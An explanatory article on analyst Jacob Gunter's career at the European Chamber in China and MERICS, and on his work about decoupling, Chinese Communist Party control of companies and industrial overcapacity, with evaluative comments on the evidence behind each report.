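# Jacob Gunter: career and work on China's economy, from the EU Chamber of Commerce in China to MERICS

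## Education, positions and the two institutions

Jacob Gunter is an analyst of China's economy and heads the "Economy and Industry" program at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. Before joining MERICS in 2021, he worked in Beijing for the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (the European Chamber), which represents European companies operating in the country, and drafted many of its policy papers. According to his official MERICS biography, his fields include China's political economy, innovation in China, and how the EU can compete better with China in third markets, meaning countries outside both.

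Most of his larger publications appeared under an institution's name or with co-authors, so it matters who employed him at the time and what kind of text that employer publishes. The European Chamber lobbies governments on behalf of companies, while MERICS publishes research.

### Education and career

Gunter earned a Bachelor of Science in Business Administration, in international business, from the University of Denver's Daniels College of Business. He then took a dual master's in Sinology and international studies from Johns Hopkins SAIS, a graduate school of international affairs, and Nanjing University, which teach the program jointly at the Hopkins-Nanjing Center in Nanjing. ASIFMA, a trade association for the financial industry in Asia, says in a speaker biography from his Chamber years (*Jacob Gunter*) that he wrote his thesis in Chinese and became highly fluent in Mandarin. Mandarin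 is useful in his work because ministries in Beijing issue their plans and notices in Chinese, often without a translation.

Neither biography gives dates for the degrees. The official one lists Beijing, Nanjing, Shanghai and Yuyao, a city in Zhejiang province, as places where he studied and worked. Nanjing fits his master's degree and Beijing fits his work at the Chamber, but the biography does not link any school or employer to Shanghai or Yuyao.

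He joined the European Chamber's Beijing office in 2017. His title there was Senior Policy and Communications Manager, and the official biography also calls him the Chamber's "Lead Pen", the person chiefly responsible for drafting. According to ASIFMA's version, he led work on the annual Executive Position Paper, several local position papers and two thematic reports, one of them a joint project with MERICS. He also contributed heavily to the Business Confidence Survey, the Chamber's yearly poll of its members, by helping to draft the questionnaire and analyse the answers.

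The exact month of his move to Berlin is uncertain, but it fell between March and August 2021. On 2 March he spoke for the Chamber in a recorded talk on investment and trade, published by EIAS (2021), a Brussels institute for Asian studies. By 12 August he was a Senior Analyst at MERICS, commenting in its *China Briefing* (2021) on a 9 percent rise in Chinese producer prices. He expected Beijing to put growth ahead of inflation that year, partly because it could hold down commodity costs through state-owned producers. In October he co-wrote a MERICS report with his colleagues Alexander Brown and Max J. Zenglein.

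His later promotions can also be dated only approximately. He was still a Senior Analyst on 15 March 2022, when he spoke at an online session on the geopolitics of doing business in China, listed in GRC World Forums' *Jacob Gunter*. He was Lead Analyst by April 2025, when he discussed the new American tariffs on the MERICS podcast episode *The China-US trade war and implications for the EU, with Jacob Gunter*. He was Head of Program by September 2025, the date on his author page at the foreign-policy magazine *Internationale Politik Quarterly*, IPQ's *Jacob Gunter*.

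Gunter's official biography credits him with "ten years of experience in China", including "the most recent four years" at the Chamber. Both figures count back from his move to MERICS in 2021, so the four years are 2017 to 2021, and the ten would put the start of his time in China at about 2011. GRC World Forums printed the same words in March 2022, and they were still in use in 2026 on *Jacob Gunter*, his contributor page at the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. By March 2026 he had been at MERICS for longer than he had been at the Chamber. The ASIFMA biography has "nearly nine years" instead of ten. It cannot be much older than the move, because it mentions a report that the Chamber published in January 2021. Rounding may explain the difference.

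### What the European Chamber and MERICS do

Fifty-one European companies founded the Chamber in October 2000, about a year before China joined the World Trade Organization, to monitor how Beijing carried out the commitments it was making to join. By July 2021 it had more than 1,700 members in nine Chinese cities, according to the local news site iChongqing. Its stated mission is to be an independent voice of European business and to seek better market access and operating conditions.

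Member companies fund the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China through their fees, and advertising brings in some money too. In 2021, the Chamber offered advertisers in *EURObiz*, a magazine that members receive free, a readership of 24,000 European and Chinese executives and government officials. The Chamber wants to reach officials as well as businesses. It is registered with a Chinese ministry and takes its members' complaints to Chinese and European authorities.

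The opening note of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China's *European Business in China Position Paper 2020/2021* (2020) presents it as the view of the Chamber, compiled jointly by its working groups, fora and member companies. Companies in the same industry bring their grievances and requests to a working group, and the Chamber's staff turn the results into recommendations that the whole membership can support. The drafter influences emphasis, order and wording, but the conclusions belong to the members, and readers can't tell where the drafter would have put things differently. Gunter also spoke for the Chamber in the EIAS talk of March 2021, where the interviewer asked him how the Chamber perceived trade relations and how it made a "single European voice" out of the differing interests of the EU's member states.

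MERICS differs from the Chamber in both its funding and what it produces. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set the institute up in 2013 and has been its main funder. MERICS's *Xi's call for common prosperity signals a new period of populism* (2021), an excerpt from one of its newsletters, ends with an offer of subscriptions for individuals and memberships for institutions and businesses. Members get privileged access to publications. The podcast on the tariffs was part of a project that received funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. MERICS therefore receives some corporate money, and some of its income comes from the EU, whose China policy its staff try to inform. A company that buys a membership still has less influence over what is published than one that sits in a Chamber working group and helps to write the recommendations.

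The institute's analysts usually sign their work, although some short newsletter items are unsigned. Signing affects what they can write. In September 2021, after China applied to join the CPTPP, a trade agreement among eleven Pacific countries, Gunter suggested two likely motives in MERICS's *China Essentials* (2021). Beijing might really want to join, and use the negotiations to win exemptions from the rules on subsidies and state-owned enterprises (companies owned by a central or local government). Or, in what he called the more cynical goal, it might want to delay the pact's enlargement and treat a refusal as evidence that foreign powers were "containing" China. A chamber that needs Chinese ministries to keep receiving its delegations would probably not publish that under its own name.

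In the same newsletter, Gunter discussed the World Bank's recent decision to scrap its *Doing Business* ranking after an audit cast doubt on the results for several countries. China had climbed from 78th to 31st place between 2017 and 2020. He took the affair as a sign of Beijing's growing influence over international institutions and thought China's true rank was likely lower. But he also cited surveys by the European, German and American chambers in China as evidence of some real improvement, since they had recorded modest progress on the administrative burden of doing business. He had helped to design and analyse one of these surveys in his old job. It is reasonable evidence on this point, because a lobby has little to gain from reporting that conditions have improved. A poll of members is weaker evidence on other questions, because the companies have a stake in the answer and those that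 have left China are not included.

At MERICS, Gunter still wrote for readers much like the Chamber's members. His August 2021 comment in MERICS's *China Essentials* (2021), on reports that the Chinese state had taken a small stake with a board seat in a ByteDance company, ended by advising European firms to watch political risk more closely and strengthen their compliance departments on anything to do with data.

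### The sanctions of March 2021

Between Gunter's two dated posts, the Chinese government sanctioned MERICS. On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and one organisation over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China's Foreign Ministry responded the same day by sanctioning ten people and four organisations: MERICS, a committee of the EU's member states, the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee and a Danish foundation. The ministry accused them of harming China's sovereignty and interests and of spreading disinformation. Baito's *Mercator Institute for China Studies*, an employer profile on a job site, attributes the sanctions on MERICS to the institute's critical statements on Chinese policies.

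The ministry barred the people concerned and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and the organisations linked to them from doing business with China. None of the ten people it named worked at MERICS. The announcement left unclear whether the entry ban also covered ordinary employees of a listed institute. That doubt is a problem for a China researcher, because interviews, factory visits and conferences depend on getting a visa. Chinese scholars and officials also now had a reason to avoid the institute.

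Gunter's last dated appearance for the Chamber was twenty days before the sanctions list came out, so he very likely joined MERICS after it had been sanctioned. He had worked in China for years before that. The Chamber had published its joint report with MERICS two months before the list came out.

The dispute also stalled the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment, a treaty on market access and fair competition that EU and Chinese negotiators had concluded in December 2020 and that Gunter had discussed for the Chamber. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported in June 2021 that the European Parliament had warned it would not examine the agreement while several of its members and European bodies were under Chinese sanctions. Brown and Sebastian (2021), in *China Industries Briefing*, observed that EU firms were nevertheless increasing their investment in China, because the country remained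 an important source of revenue while the pandemic depressed the world economy. Both of Gunter's employers have had to deal with this conflict between political tensions and companies' financial interests.

### Terms

*Industrial policy* is government action that steers money and support to chosen industries. In July 2021, for example, six Chinese ministries and agencies set out to develop 10,000 "little giants" by 2025. These are small companies that excel in a narrow field, such as collaborative robots. Brown and Sebastian saw the plan partly as a way to get capital to firms that struggle to get loans, since China's state-run banks prefer to lend to state-owned enterprises.

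The same plan served *self-reliance*, Beijing's aim of making critical technologies and goods at home instead of importing them. It called for industrial software under Chinese control and supply chains with more technological autonomy. A European supplier can lose Chinese customers as a result if officials steer those customers towards a new local competitor, even where no rule shuts the supplier out. Brown and Sebastian also thought a little giant might be a useful partner for a European firm that wants to source more inside China to protect itself from political friction.

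*Decoupling* is the separation of economies linked by trade, investment, technology or data. Either side can start it, and the term covers anything from a ban on one component to a full break. The Atlantic Council's *Decoupling Reshoring versus Dual Circulation* (2021) contrasts a Western mix of decoupling and "reshoring" (bringing production back to the home country) with China's policy of "dual circulation", which gives the domestic market the leading role and keeps foreign trade in support. *Course correction* (Brown, Gunter and Zenglein, October 2021) describes a China that stops short of a full break, staying in the global economy but hedging, and increasingly doing so on its own terms.

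*Overcapacity* means more production capacity than firms can use profitably. Large exports alone do not prove it, because a country may export a lot simply by being good at making things. The argument that China has overcapacity is that supply keeps growing while domestic demand stays weak, so the excess has to go abroad. *China shock 2.0*, published by the Centre for European Reform in 2026, makes this argument with car exports. Analysts had expected China to export 10 million cars a year by the end of the decade, but it reached that annual rate in the last quarter of 2025. The volume of all Chinese exports grew more than twice as fast as world trade that year, and the country's trade surplus reached a record 1.2 trillion dollars. An episode of MERICS's *China Podcast* on overcapacity, with Gunter and his colleague Esther Goreichy, starts from that surplus.

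Export controls ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The United States and its allies have used them to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. China has applied its own to rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. In a 2025 comment in MERICS's *China Essentials*, signed as Head of Program, Gunter argued that China's controls had helped it fend off US tariffs and deter other countries from acting against its interests. He also warned that investment in China was collapsing, borrowing costs had shot up, and growth would cool without further debt relief.

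## Decoupling and the Belt and Road: the European Chamber years

According to a contributor's note in the decoupling report that the European Chamber (2021) published with MERICS, Gunter was "Lead Pen" of the Chamber's Executive Position Papers of 2018, 2019 and 2020. These papers open the Chamber's much longer annual volume. The note also lists him as Lead Pen of two thematic reports: *18 Months Since Davos*, an audit of China's reform agenda after Xi Jinping's 2017 speech in Davos, and *The Road Less Travelled*, on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad.

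His part in the Business Confidence Survey is less clear. According to the note, he led the surveys in those three years, while ASIFMA credits him only with a large contribution. ASIFMA's version is probably safer, since it names the tasks. Gunter also worked under an editor, Carl Hayward, general manager of the Beijing chapter, who had overseen and edited all the Chamber's publications since 2013.

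### From complaint to recommendation

The Chamber's Position Paper usually runs to about 400 pages, and its president, Jörg Wuttke, wrote in the foreword to the 2020/2021 edition that the staff have to leave problems out to keep it from getting longer. The executive part combines the complaints of separate industries into one argument for politicians.

Foreign banks complained that China had lifted its caps on foreign ownership only after domestic banks had filled the market. Even then, they struggled to get licences, and they expected their market share, already below 2 percent, to shrink. Carmakers fared better, as several bought out or enlarged their stakes in joint ventures once the caps in their industry ended. The paper grouped both cases under the label "one economy, two systems", meaning that China was opening one half of its economy and wanted European investment there, while protecting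 state-owned enterprises in the other half.

European officials often asked the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China whether they should push for deeper engagement or accept that the state-driven half would win. The Chamber answered that they should "build a toolkit that will work either way". The EU would screen investments by state-backed companies and adopt the International Procurement Instrument, which limits bids from countries that keep their own public contracts closed. If China opened up, the EU would never need to use these tools, and if it didn't, European companies would have some protection. This let the Chamber ask for defences without giving up on China opening. But its answer doesn't account for the risk that Beijing may retaliate when the EU adopts a tool, even if the EU never uses it. The Chamber itself warns at length in the same paper that China punishes foreign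 exporters for their governments' decisions.

The paper also argued early on that European companies weren't decoupling from China. In the Business Confidence Survey of February 2020, 11 percent of members were considering moving current or planned investment elsewhere, near the bottom of the ten-year range of 10 to 22 percent. In a separate survey on the trade war in September 2019, 8 percent were moving production out of China and 6 percent were investing more. They were more worried about politics. Forty-three percent thought the business environment had become more political over the past year, and 10 percent thought it had become less political.

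The European Chamber uses papers like this one to lobby. In February 2020, a delegation took the previous year's Position Paper and the new Belt and Road report to Brussels to present to the Commission, the Parliament and the member states' Council, according to the Chamber's *European Tour 2020 Fruitfully Concluded* (2020).

### *The Road Less Travelled*

The European Chamber published its Belt and Road report, *The Road Less Travelled*, on 16 January 2020, based on a member survey and interviews. The European Chamber (2020) found that only 20 of 132 respondents had bid on a project, and only two had found projects through public information. Business partners or local governments had brought in most of those that took part. Nearly all played small roles, such as supplying one technology or experience of the recipient country, and most respondents called their share "crumbs from the table".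 A slightly larger group had gained indirectly from new freight routes and growing trade, according to the report's abstract.

China's state-owned enterprises grew in a home market with little foreign competition, and their huge sales there lowered their costs. Many also became vertically integrated, so one group can supply the finance, materials, construction and later services for a project. When they go abroad, the state also gives them cheap loans and political support. European companies used to compete with them mainly inside China but now also face them in third markets.

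Finance made this worse. *European firms just 'filling the gaps' in China's BRI* (Graupner, 2020) reported that lenders such as the World Bank stayed away because the projects were too opaque to meet their criteria. Chinese banks and companies therefore supplied almost all the money. The Chamber also worried that China's national champions would use the projects to spread Chinese technical standards, although the decoupling report a year later called the results of that effort mixed.

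The Chamber wanted China to make the program open and multilateral, but advised the EU not to wait for that. According to Reuters' *European firms get 'crumbs' from China's Belt and Road* (2020), the Chamber asked Brussels to review competition law and to subject Chinese bidders for European public contracts to the restrictions that EU companies face in China. In its invitation to the launch, the Chamber also called for the EU's 2018 connectivity plan to compete with the program, so that recipient countries could demand better terms from Beijing.

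The survey is good evidence that projects were hard to find. It is weaker evidence of exclusion, because many of the 112 companies that never bid may have had nothing to sell to a port or a railway. The survey also cannot measure subsidies. About 40 percent of respondents saw vertical integration among Chinese state-owned companies, but this figure reflects competitors' perceptions. Wuttke said that Chinese champions won an unusually large proportion of contracts compared with multilateral development schemes, but verifying this would require data on the contracts themselves.

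### The decoupling report of January 2021

*Decoupling: Severed Ties and Patchwork Globalisation* followed on 14 January 2021. It has nine named authors: Gunter, Ester Cañada Amela, Tom Groot Haar and Carl Hayward of the Chamber, and Rebecca Arcesati, Mikko Huotari, John Lee, Caroline Meinhardt and Max J. Zenglein of MERICS.

In *Decoupling*, Cañada Amela, Groot Haar and colleagues concluded that the trade war had largely failed to drive companies home, while the technology war was doing real damage. They also traced decoupling much further back than Donald Trump's tariffs. China had long let foreign companies into the sectors where it needed their technology and kept them out of others. In high-speed rail, for example, it required technology transfers in return for access, then used public procurement to favour its own companies once they were strong enough.

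Tariffs did less harm than expected because large companies could reroute their goods. One furniture manufacturer had supplied the American market from China and the Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese markets from Japan. It switched to supplying the US from Japan and the three Asian markets from China, so it no longer shipped goods between China and the US. Smaller companies with a single factory could not do this.

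The paper divides decoupling into four categories and nine layers, and sorts members' concerns into three levels of urgency. The last column below gives the share of general survey respondents who expected harm.

| Category | Layer | Urgency | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Politics | Moderate | 59% |
| Macro | Finance | Moderate | 70% |
| Trade | Supply chains | Moderate | 68% |
| Trade | Critical inputs | Already major | 49% |
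| Innovation | Research and development | Not ranked | Not asked |
| Innovation | Standards | Growing fast | 68% |
| Digital | Data governance | Growing fast | 76% |
| Digital | Network equipment | Already major | 85%, asked together with telecoms services |
| Digital | Telecoms services | Already major | 85%, asked together with network equipment |

The urgency ranking doesn't follow the survey. The authors put critical inputs in the top level although they came last among respondents, and rated finance as moderate although it came third. They explain that the survey counts how many companies expect harm, not how bad it would be. A carmaker that loses its chips is in far more trouble than a bank that can't send employee data abroad. This reasoning is sensible, but it leaves the ranking dependent on interviews and the authors' judgement.

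### What the surveys can show

The general survey drew 120 answers. Smaller surveys of working groups drew 13 answers on finance, 16 on critical inputs, 17 on data and 30 on standards. There were also dozens of interviews with companies and experts, which led to changes in the original eight-layer design.

The report is most useful for what members know at first hand, such as which licence they failed to get or which component they can't replace. Its percentages aren't representative of European companies in general, because about 7 percent of members answered the general survey and those worried about decoupling had more reason to take part. The answers are also mostly forecasts. About 51 percent reported a negative impact already, while 72 percent expected one.

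Some of the wording pushed respondents towards a pessimistic answer. One question stated that China's laws were signalling to Chinese companies to prefer domestic technology, then asked what impact "these risks" had on European vendors. Respondents rated their overall exposure as fairly low at the start, but gave more pessimistic answers later about the separate layers. The authors thought respondents were discovering how exposed they were, but it's just as possible that the long list of dangers made them more worried.

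Other results run against the lobby's interest. Members ranked decoupling last among nine business challenges, behind the pandemic, the slowdown, Chinese competitors and rising wages. The finding that big companies had coped well with tariffs also runs against that interest.

### Critical inputs and export controls

Gunter presented the trade chapters with Meinhardt in the European Chamber's podcast *Trade Decoupling*. The chapter on critical inputs, which are goods with few or no alternative suppliers, mainly covers semiconductors, software and rare earths.

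American export controls can apply to a European company in two ways. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product needs an American licence for sale to a blacklisted buyer if American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. The Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Washington tightened against Huawei in 2020, depends on how the product was made. A chip with no American parts can need a licence if its maker used American software, technology or equipment.

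In one passage, the European Chamber report treats the 25 percent threshold as an exemption from the product rule, but the two are separate tests. The report concludes that Huawei's blacklisting left most European chipmakers untouched because their products were below the threshold. Because the tests are separate, that conclusion was probably too reassuring, and the report itself says elsewhere that in September 2020 Huawei lost all its suppliers of the chips it needed.

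China could also restrict exports. Japanese companies said it suddenly stopped selling rare earths to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands, though Beijing denied an embargo. They spent the next decade finding other suppliers, recycling and using less. The Export Control Law of December 2020 gave Beijing a formal way to cut off exports, and Xi had just called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China as a deterrent. The EU's new export rules were much narrower and dealt mainly with surveillance technology.

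In the survey on critical inputs, 27 percent of the European companies said that their products relied on American chips or software that had no alternative, and 20 percent said the same of their manufacturing equipment. Nearly all the percentages in this survey are multiples of one fifteenth, so these figures represent about four and three companies respectively. Most respondents imported no more than 15 percent of their components by value, but value is a poor measure of exposure because one missing part can stop a factory. A maker of industrial tools said in an interview that it would have to shut its Chinese operations if it lost access to a single American processor.

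Carmakers in China faced an early supply disruption in late 2020, when a chip shortage, caused partly by the pandemic and partly by Chinese stockpiling, forced many to halt production of their less profitable models. By then, most companies had checked their own supplies but not those of their suppliers and customers. The authors advised them to check those too, and warned that stockpiles only buy time. They asked the EU to keep its own controls narrow and proportionate.

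### The digital chapters

Gunter discussed the digital chapters with Lee and Arcesati in another podcast, the European Chamber's *Digital Decoupling*. China had imposed many of the digital barriers before the trade war.

Chinese companies had an advantage of scale in data. A Chinese company could usually send the data it collected in Europe back home, which gave it a potential pool of more than 1.8 billion users. A European company had much more trouble getting data out of China, so it was left with separate pools of 1.4 billion users there and 450 million in Europe. The Chinese advantage was already shrinking, because a European court ruling in 2020 had made exporters of personal data responsible for checking how it would be protected abroad.

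Makers of network equipment were under pressure from both the American and Chinese governments. The Trump administration's Clean Network program aimed to remove Chinese technology from American networks, and American officials asked one European company about the nationality of the people who had written a piece of its software. Beijing wanted "autonomous and controllable" technology. Some European suppliers gained at first, as Chinese customers replaced American products, but they expected to be replaced too once local products were good enough. Certifying a product as "autonomous and controllable" required approval from a dozen ministries and took nine to twelve months.

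The problem in telecoms services also affected companies in other industries. A foreign retailer that wanted its own online shop in China needed a joint venture with a local company to get the licence. Beijing had announced in 2019 that it would open internet access services in the capital to foreigners, but as far as the Chamber knew, none of the companies that tried to apply could find the application forms.

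### Dual systems or flexible architecture

Companies that wanted to keep selling in China and the US saw two ways to adapt. With *dual systems*, a company runs one supply chain and research operation for China and another for the rest of the world. With *flexible architecture*, it builds one product from neutral parts wherever it can and develops separate, swappable versions of the sensitive parts.

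For a European carmaker, exhausts and door handles are neutral, because neither Washington nor Beijing minds where they come from. The navigation, cloud connection and self-driving software are sensitive, as are the electronic control units, of which a modern car can have more than a hundred. Under dual systems, the carmaker develops all the sensitive technology twice, which the manufacturers interviewed expected to double research costs in some areas. Whether it can afford this depends on how many cars it sells in China. If a separate Chinese system cost a hypothetical 500 million euros, it would add 500 euros to the cost of each car over a million cars, but 10,000 euros over 50,000 cars. A company that makes half its sales in China may therefore go ahead, while one that makes a tenth there may leave.

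Flexible architecture is cheaper as long as the list of sensitive parts is short and stable. If the carmaker knows that only the self-driving system has to be separate, it can localise that and share everything else. But each new restriction adds another part to the list and may force a redesign of the parts around it. The choice therefore depends on predicting what governments will do, which the company is badly placed to do. This is also why the paper asked governments for predictable limits as well as fewer of them.

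Chemical producers could bear dual systems more easily because they make the same goods in large volumes for years. Small European banks had no good choice, since they rely on centralised global IT and do too little business in China to pay for a second system.

### The reading in the Chinese press

On the day of publication, Global Times' *Trump's decoupling with China hurts Europe's supply line* (2021) said the Chamber should blame Washington. The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily* group, reported the 27 percent figure as if it covered "European companies" in general, though it represented about four companies. It did mention members' concerns about China's self-reliance and export control law. Cui Hongjian, of the China Institute of International Studies, called such worries baseless and advised European businesses to complain to Joe Biden's incoming administration.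 At a press briefing that day, Gao Feng, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said that China had no intention of decoupling.

Cui had a point about chips, where American rules posed the most immediate threat to European supplies. His point doesn't apply to online shops or telecoms licences, where the barriers were Beijing's own. The article also left out the report's history of selective opening, although the European Chamber (2021) had included it in the launch statement and said it had begun to drive decoupling several years before the trade war. Wuttke, whom the newspaper also interviewed, wanted both capitals to tone down the aggression. He expected no quick change under Biden and compared the consensus in Washington to an aircraft that is very hard to turn.

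## Party control and overcapacity: research at MERICS

At the European Chamber, Gunter had drafted papers that divided China's economy into one part open to European companies and another reserved for state-owned enterprises. At MERICS he moved away from that division. *The party knows best* (Zenglein and Gunter, 2023) argues that Xi Jinping cares less about who owns a company than about what it can do for China's strategic goals. The report's case studies of the internet company Alibaba and the shipping company COSCO appear under Gunter's name.

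### Strategic use over ownership

Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, private firms were meant to supply growth and innovation, while state-owned enterprises kept the economy stable. Xi kept this arrangement at first, but Zenglein and Gunter think two shocks changed his mind. Heavy corporate debt and a turbulent stock market in 2015 and 2016 made private investment look like a danger to the financial system. Then, in 2018, the US government threatened to cut off the telecoms manufacturer ZTE from American technology, and Xi stopped trusting foreign suppliers.

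The authors now place companies on a grid according to their strategic relevance and how tightly the party controls them. Strategic relevance is highest for companies that close a gap between Chinese and foreign technology.

| Party control | Keeps the economy running | Drives higher-value growth | Closes technology gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Tencent's games, private tutoring | High-speed rail, shipping | SMIC's chips, Alibaba's chip development |
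| Moderate | Real estate, rail freight | Alibaba's cloud and online marketplaces | Alibaba's AI, Huawei's operating system |
| Low | Retail, local state-owned enterprises | Consumer brands such as Xiaomi and Geely | Tesla, BASF |

The placements are the authors' judgement. Alibaba is in three cells because its businesses differ in how useful they are to Beijing, and local state-owned enterprises have more freedom than a private games company.

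Zenglein and Gunter divide the party's tools into three groups. The first works through ownership and management, such as a "golden share", a stake of about 1 percent that gives the state special voting rights. The second group, "sticks", includes crackdowns, blocked stock market listings and pressure to donate to social causes. The third, "carrots", includes subsidies, cheap loans, a protected home market and easier listings. In 2022, companies with "little giant" status accounted for 40 percent of new listings in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing.

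Most private companies are of too little strategic interest to get much of either, according to MERICS's *The party state’s emerging toolkit gets companies in line*, the online version of the toolkit chapter. The private share of fixed investment fell by about ten percentage points under Xi, mainly because of services and real estate, while private investment in manufacturing was growing at double-digit rates.

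### Alibaba and COSCO

Gunter uses Alibaba to show how Beijing puts pressure on companies. In November 2020 Beijing stopped the listing of Ant Financial, Alibaba's finance arm, which would have been the largest in history. Days later the market regulator published draft antitrust rules for internet platforms. State investors took golden shares in two Alibaba units, and the company set up a fund, planned to reach 15.5 billion dollars by 2025, for "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for spreading wealth more evenly. Alibaba's shares fell from 261 euros in October 2020 to 99 euros at the end of 2022. The company, which had already worked on chip design, also began investing in other parts of the chip industry.

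In 2023 Alibaba announced that it would split into six businesses. Gunter reads this as a private company "being cowed into aligning with Beijing's strategic goals", because the split would stop a politically awkward media business from holding back one that develops chips and AI. Alibaba said that separate businesses would be more flexible and could list on their own. The sequence of events fits Gunter's reading, but a conglomerate with a depressed share price might also split up for commercial reasons.

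COSCO needed no such discipline, because the central government owns it. Gunter cites estimates by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that China's shipping industry received 127 billion dollars in state financing and at least 58 billion in direct subsidies between 2010 and 2018. Foreign shipping lines can't carry goods between Chinese ports, while COSCO can offer every kind of shipping service in Europe. The state also owns many of COSCO's suppliers and customers, and can use their prices to pass support along the supply chain.

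This provides some evidence of the vertical integration that European companies reported in the Chamber's Belt and Road survey. It also shows that state support creates obligations for the company that receives it. In 2017 COSCO raised money for ships by selling shares to eight other state-owned enterprises, and Beijing can order it to help them in return.

### Ideology and growth

Zenglein and Gunter expected Xi's priorities to slow China's economic growth. They pointed to total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, which grew by 22 percent between 2003 and 2011 but only 5 percent between 2011 and 2019, although Chinese technology was advancing quickly. They attributed the slowdown to companies spending heavily on developing technology they could have bought abroad. If a Chinese machine replaces an equally good import, the factory that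 uses it produces no more than before.

The mechanism is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. They end in 2019, and the authors say most private companies came to support self-reliance only after the American measures of 2018. Most of the slowdown therefore preceded the policy they blame for it.

In the summer of 2023, as the recovery from the pandemic faltered, Beijing promised private companies fairer competition and foreign investors better conditions. Zenglein and Gunter called this a change of "tone and timing" and thought a real change of course would take much more economic and social pressure. They had a recent example, since Xi had abandoned his zero-Covid policy soon after protests in November 2022.

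### How overcapacity builds up

A company can survive for years without making a profit if Beijing values it for its strategic use. *Beyond overcapacity* (2025) examines what happens when many companies do so at once. Gunter is the first of its six authors, followed by Alexander Brown, François Chimits, Antonia Hmaidi, Abigaël Vasselier and Zenglein. In the mid-2010s, China's excess capacity was mostly in state-dominated industries such as steel and cement. The authors argue that it now also affects private companies and advanced products such as electric cars and batteries.

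MERICS's *Beyond overcapacity* begins its explanation with China's savings rate, which it puts at 34 percent, against 24 percent in middle- and high-income countries. Banks have to lend these savings, and Xi wants them to go to industry. Households that invest for themselves have fewer alternatives since the government's crackdowns on real estate and technology companies, so they too tend to follow Beijing's signals and invest in manufacturing.

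Local governments then add subsidies, cheap land and public contracts for companies in their area. When the resulting glut pushes down prices, local officials protect jobs by keeping open the weakest producers, which would close in an ordinary market. Supply therefore stays high, prices keep falling and companies look for buyers abroad. China also makes more of the goods it used to import, which widens its trade surplus further.

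Merging companies doesn't always reduce overcapacity. Shaoxing's textile dyeing and printing industry had 30 percent of the national market when officials moved its producers into one industrial zone and consolidated them. The city then expected its share to rise to 40 percent. The Communist Party's *People's Daily* presented the consolidation as a model.

Steel trade figures illustrate the last steps. In the first three quarters of 2024, China's steel exports rose by 21 percent in volume but fell by 5 percent in value, so exporters earned about a fifth less per tonne. The head of China's state planning agency described the same problem more generally, saying that some firms were producing more without increasing revenue or profit.

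The authors also cite the European Chamber's 2024 Business Confidence Survey. Of 529 companies, 36 percent already saw overcapacity and another 10 percent expected it soon. The figure was highest among carmakers and their suppliers, at 62 percent. As in the Chamber's other polls, the respondents have an interest in the results.

### The indicators applied to cars

Gunter and his co-authors studied steel, passenger vehicles, older types of chip, and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. They drew five policy indicators and four market indicators from these cases. The table applies these indicators to passenger vehicles.

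| Indicator | Passenger vehicles in China |
|---|---|
| Provincial and local support | Subsidies, cheap finance and land, and public purchasing that favours local brands |
| Central support | Purchase subsidies, mostly ended by 2022; tax exemptions worth 315 billion yuan by 2024 |
| Support for research | Part of a CSIS estimate of more than 230 billion dollars in total aid from 2009 to 2023 |
| Intervention that prevents consolidation | Local governments keep weak carmakers alive to save jobs |
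| Many state-owned enterprises | More than a third of the industry's revenue |
| High demand | The world's largest car market, with quick number plates for electric cars in big cities |
| Fierce competition | Hundreds of companies entered the electric car market |
| Low profits or losses | Widespread |
| Falling prices | A long price war |

The figure for state-owned enterprises comes from *Industrial overcapacities, with a focus on China* (Mayr, Musitz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Parliament. The MERICS report expected electric cars to be fully exempt from purchase tax until the end of 2027, but buyers have had to pay half the normal tax since January 2026.

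The early subsidies had more effect because the largest came while foreign carmakers still had to work through joint ventures, a requirement that ended in 2018 for electric cars and 2022 for petrol cars. Chinese brands could therefore reach a large scale before wholly foreign-owned competitors were allowed in. Foreign brands' market share has nearly halved in four years.

The industry association forecast sales of about 26.8 million passenger vehicles, while the carmakers' own targets added up to about 30 million, leaving some 3 million cars that the companies would have to export, store or not build. They were ordering car-carrying ships in unprecedented numbers, which suggests they planned to export many of these cars. But sales targets are often optimistic, and they don't measure factory capacity.

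The list has a weakness as a method of prediction because the authors derived it from four industries where they already suspected overcapacity, without comparing them with industries that received similar support and did not develop overcapacity. It also mixes causes such as subsidies with symptoms such as falling prices. The authors used it to forecast overcapacity in medicines, industrial machinery and medical devices, among other industries. Mayr and colleagues later used a different method and found signs of overcapacity in medicines and machinery, which supports that part of the forecast.

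### The Overcapacities Monitor

The 2025 report described a single moment, so Gunter and Esther Goreichy launched MERICS's *China Overcapacities Monitor* to track overcapacity over time. Its online charts cover investment, capacity, company finances, and consumption and exports. The October 2026 update shows that 23.8 percent of industrial firms were making losses, a record and more than in 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization. The share of capacity in use was still below its pre-pandemic level, and had fallen by 11 percent in both cars and electrical machinery. Profit margins were thinnest in chemicals, metals and cars.

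Manufacturing investment was growing at double-digit rates at the time of the 2025 report but later fell below its 2025 level. MERICS attributes the decline to pessimism among companies and to indebted local governments that can no longer afford as much support. Lower investment should slow capacity growth, but it doesn't close existing factories, and investment in high-priority industries was still rising.

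China's trade surplus narrowed in the first half of 2026 for the first time in three years. Higher energy prices and a surge in imports of electronics for AI drove the change, while Chinese consumer demand contributed little. Exports kept growing, by 17 percent to the EU and 26 percent to both Southeast Asia and Africa.

In a February 2026 MERICS comment, *China’s overcapacity threatens to reshuffle global industrial bases*, Goreichy and Gunter trace the survival of loss-making firms to bank lending. About 30 percent of medium- and long-term loans went to industrial firms in 2024, twice the share of the previous decade. Provincial leaders have a reason to keep this credit flowing because Beijing judges them partly on jobs and growth.

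### Competitive advantage or excess supply

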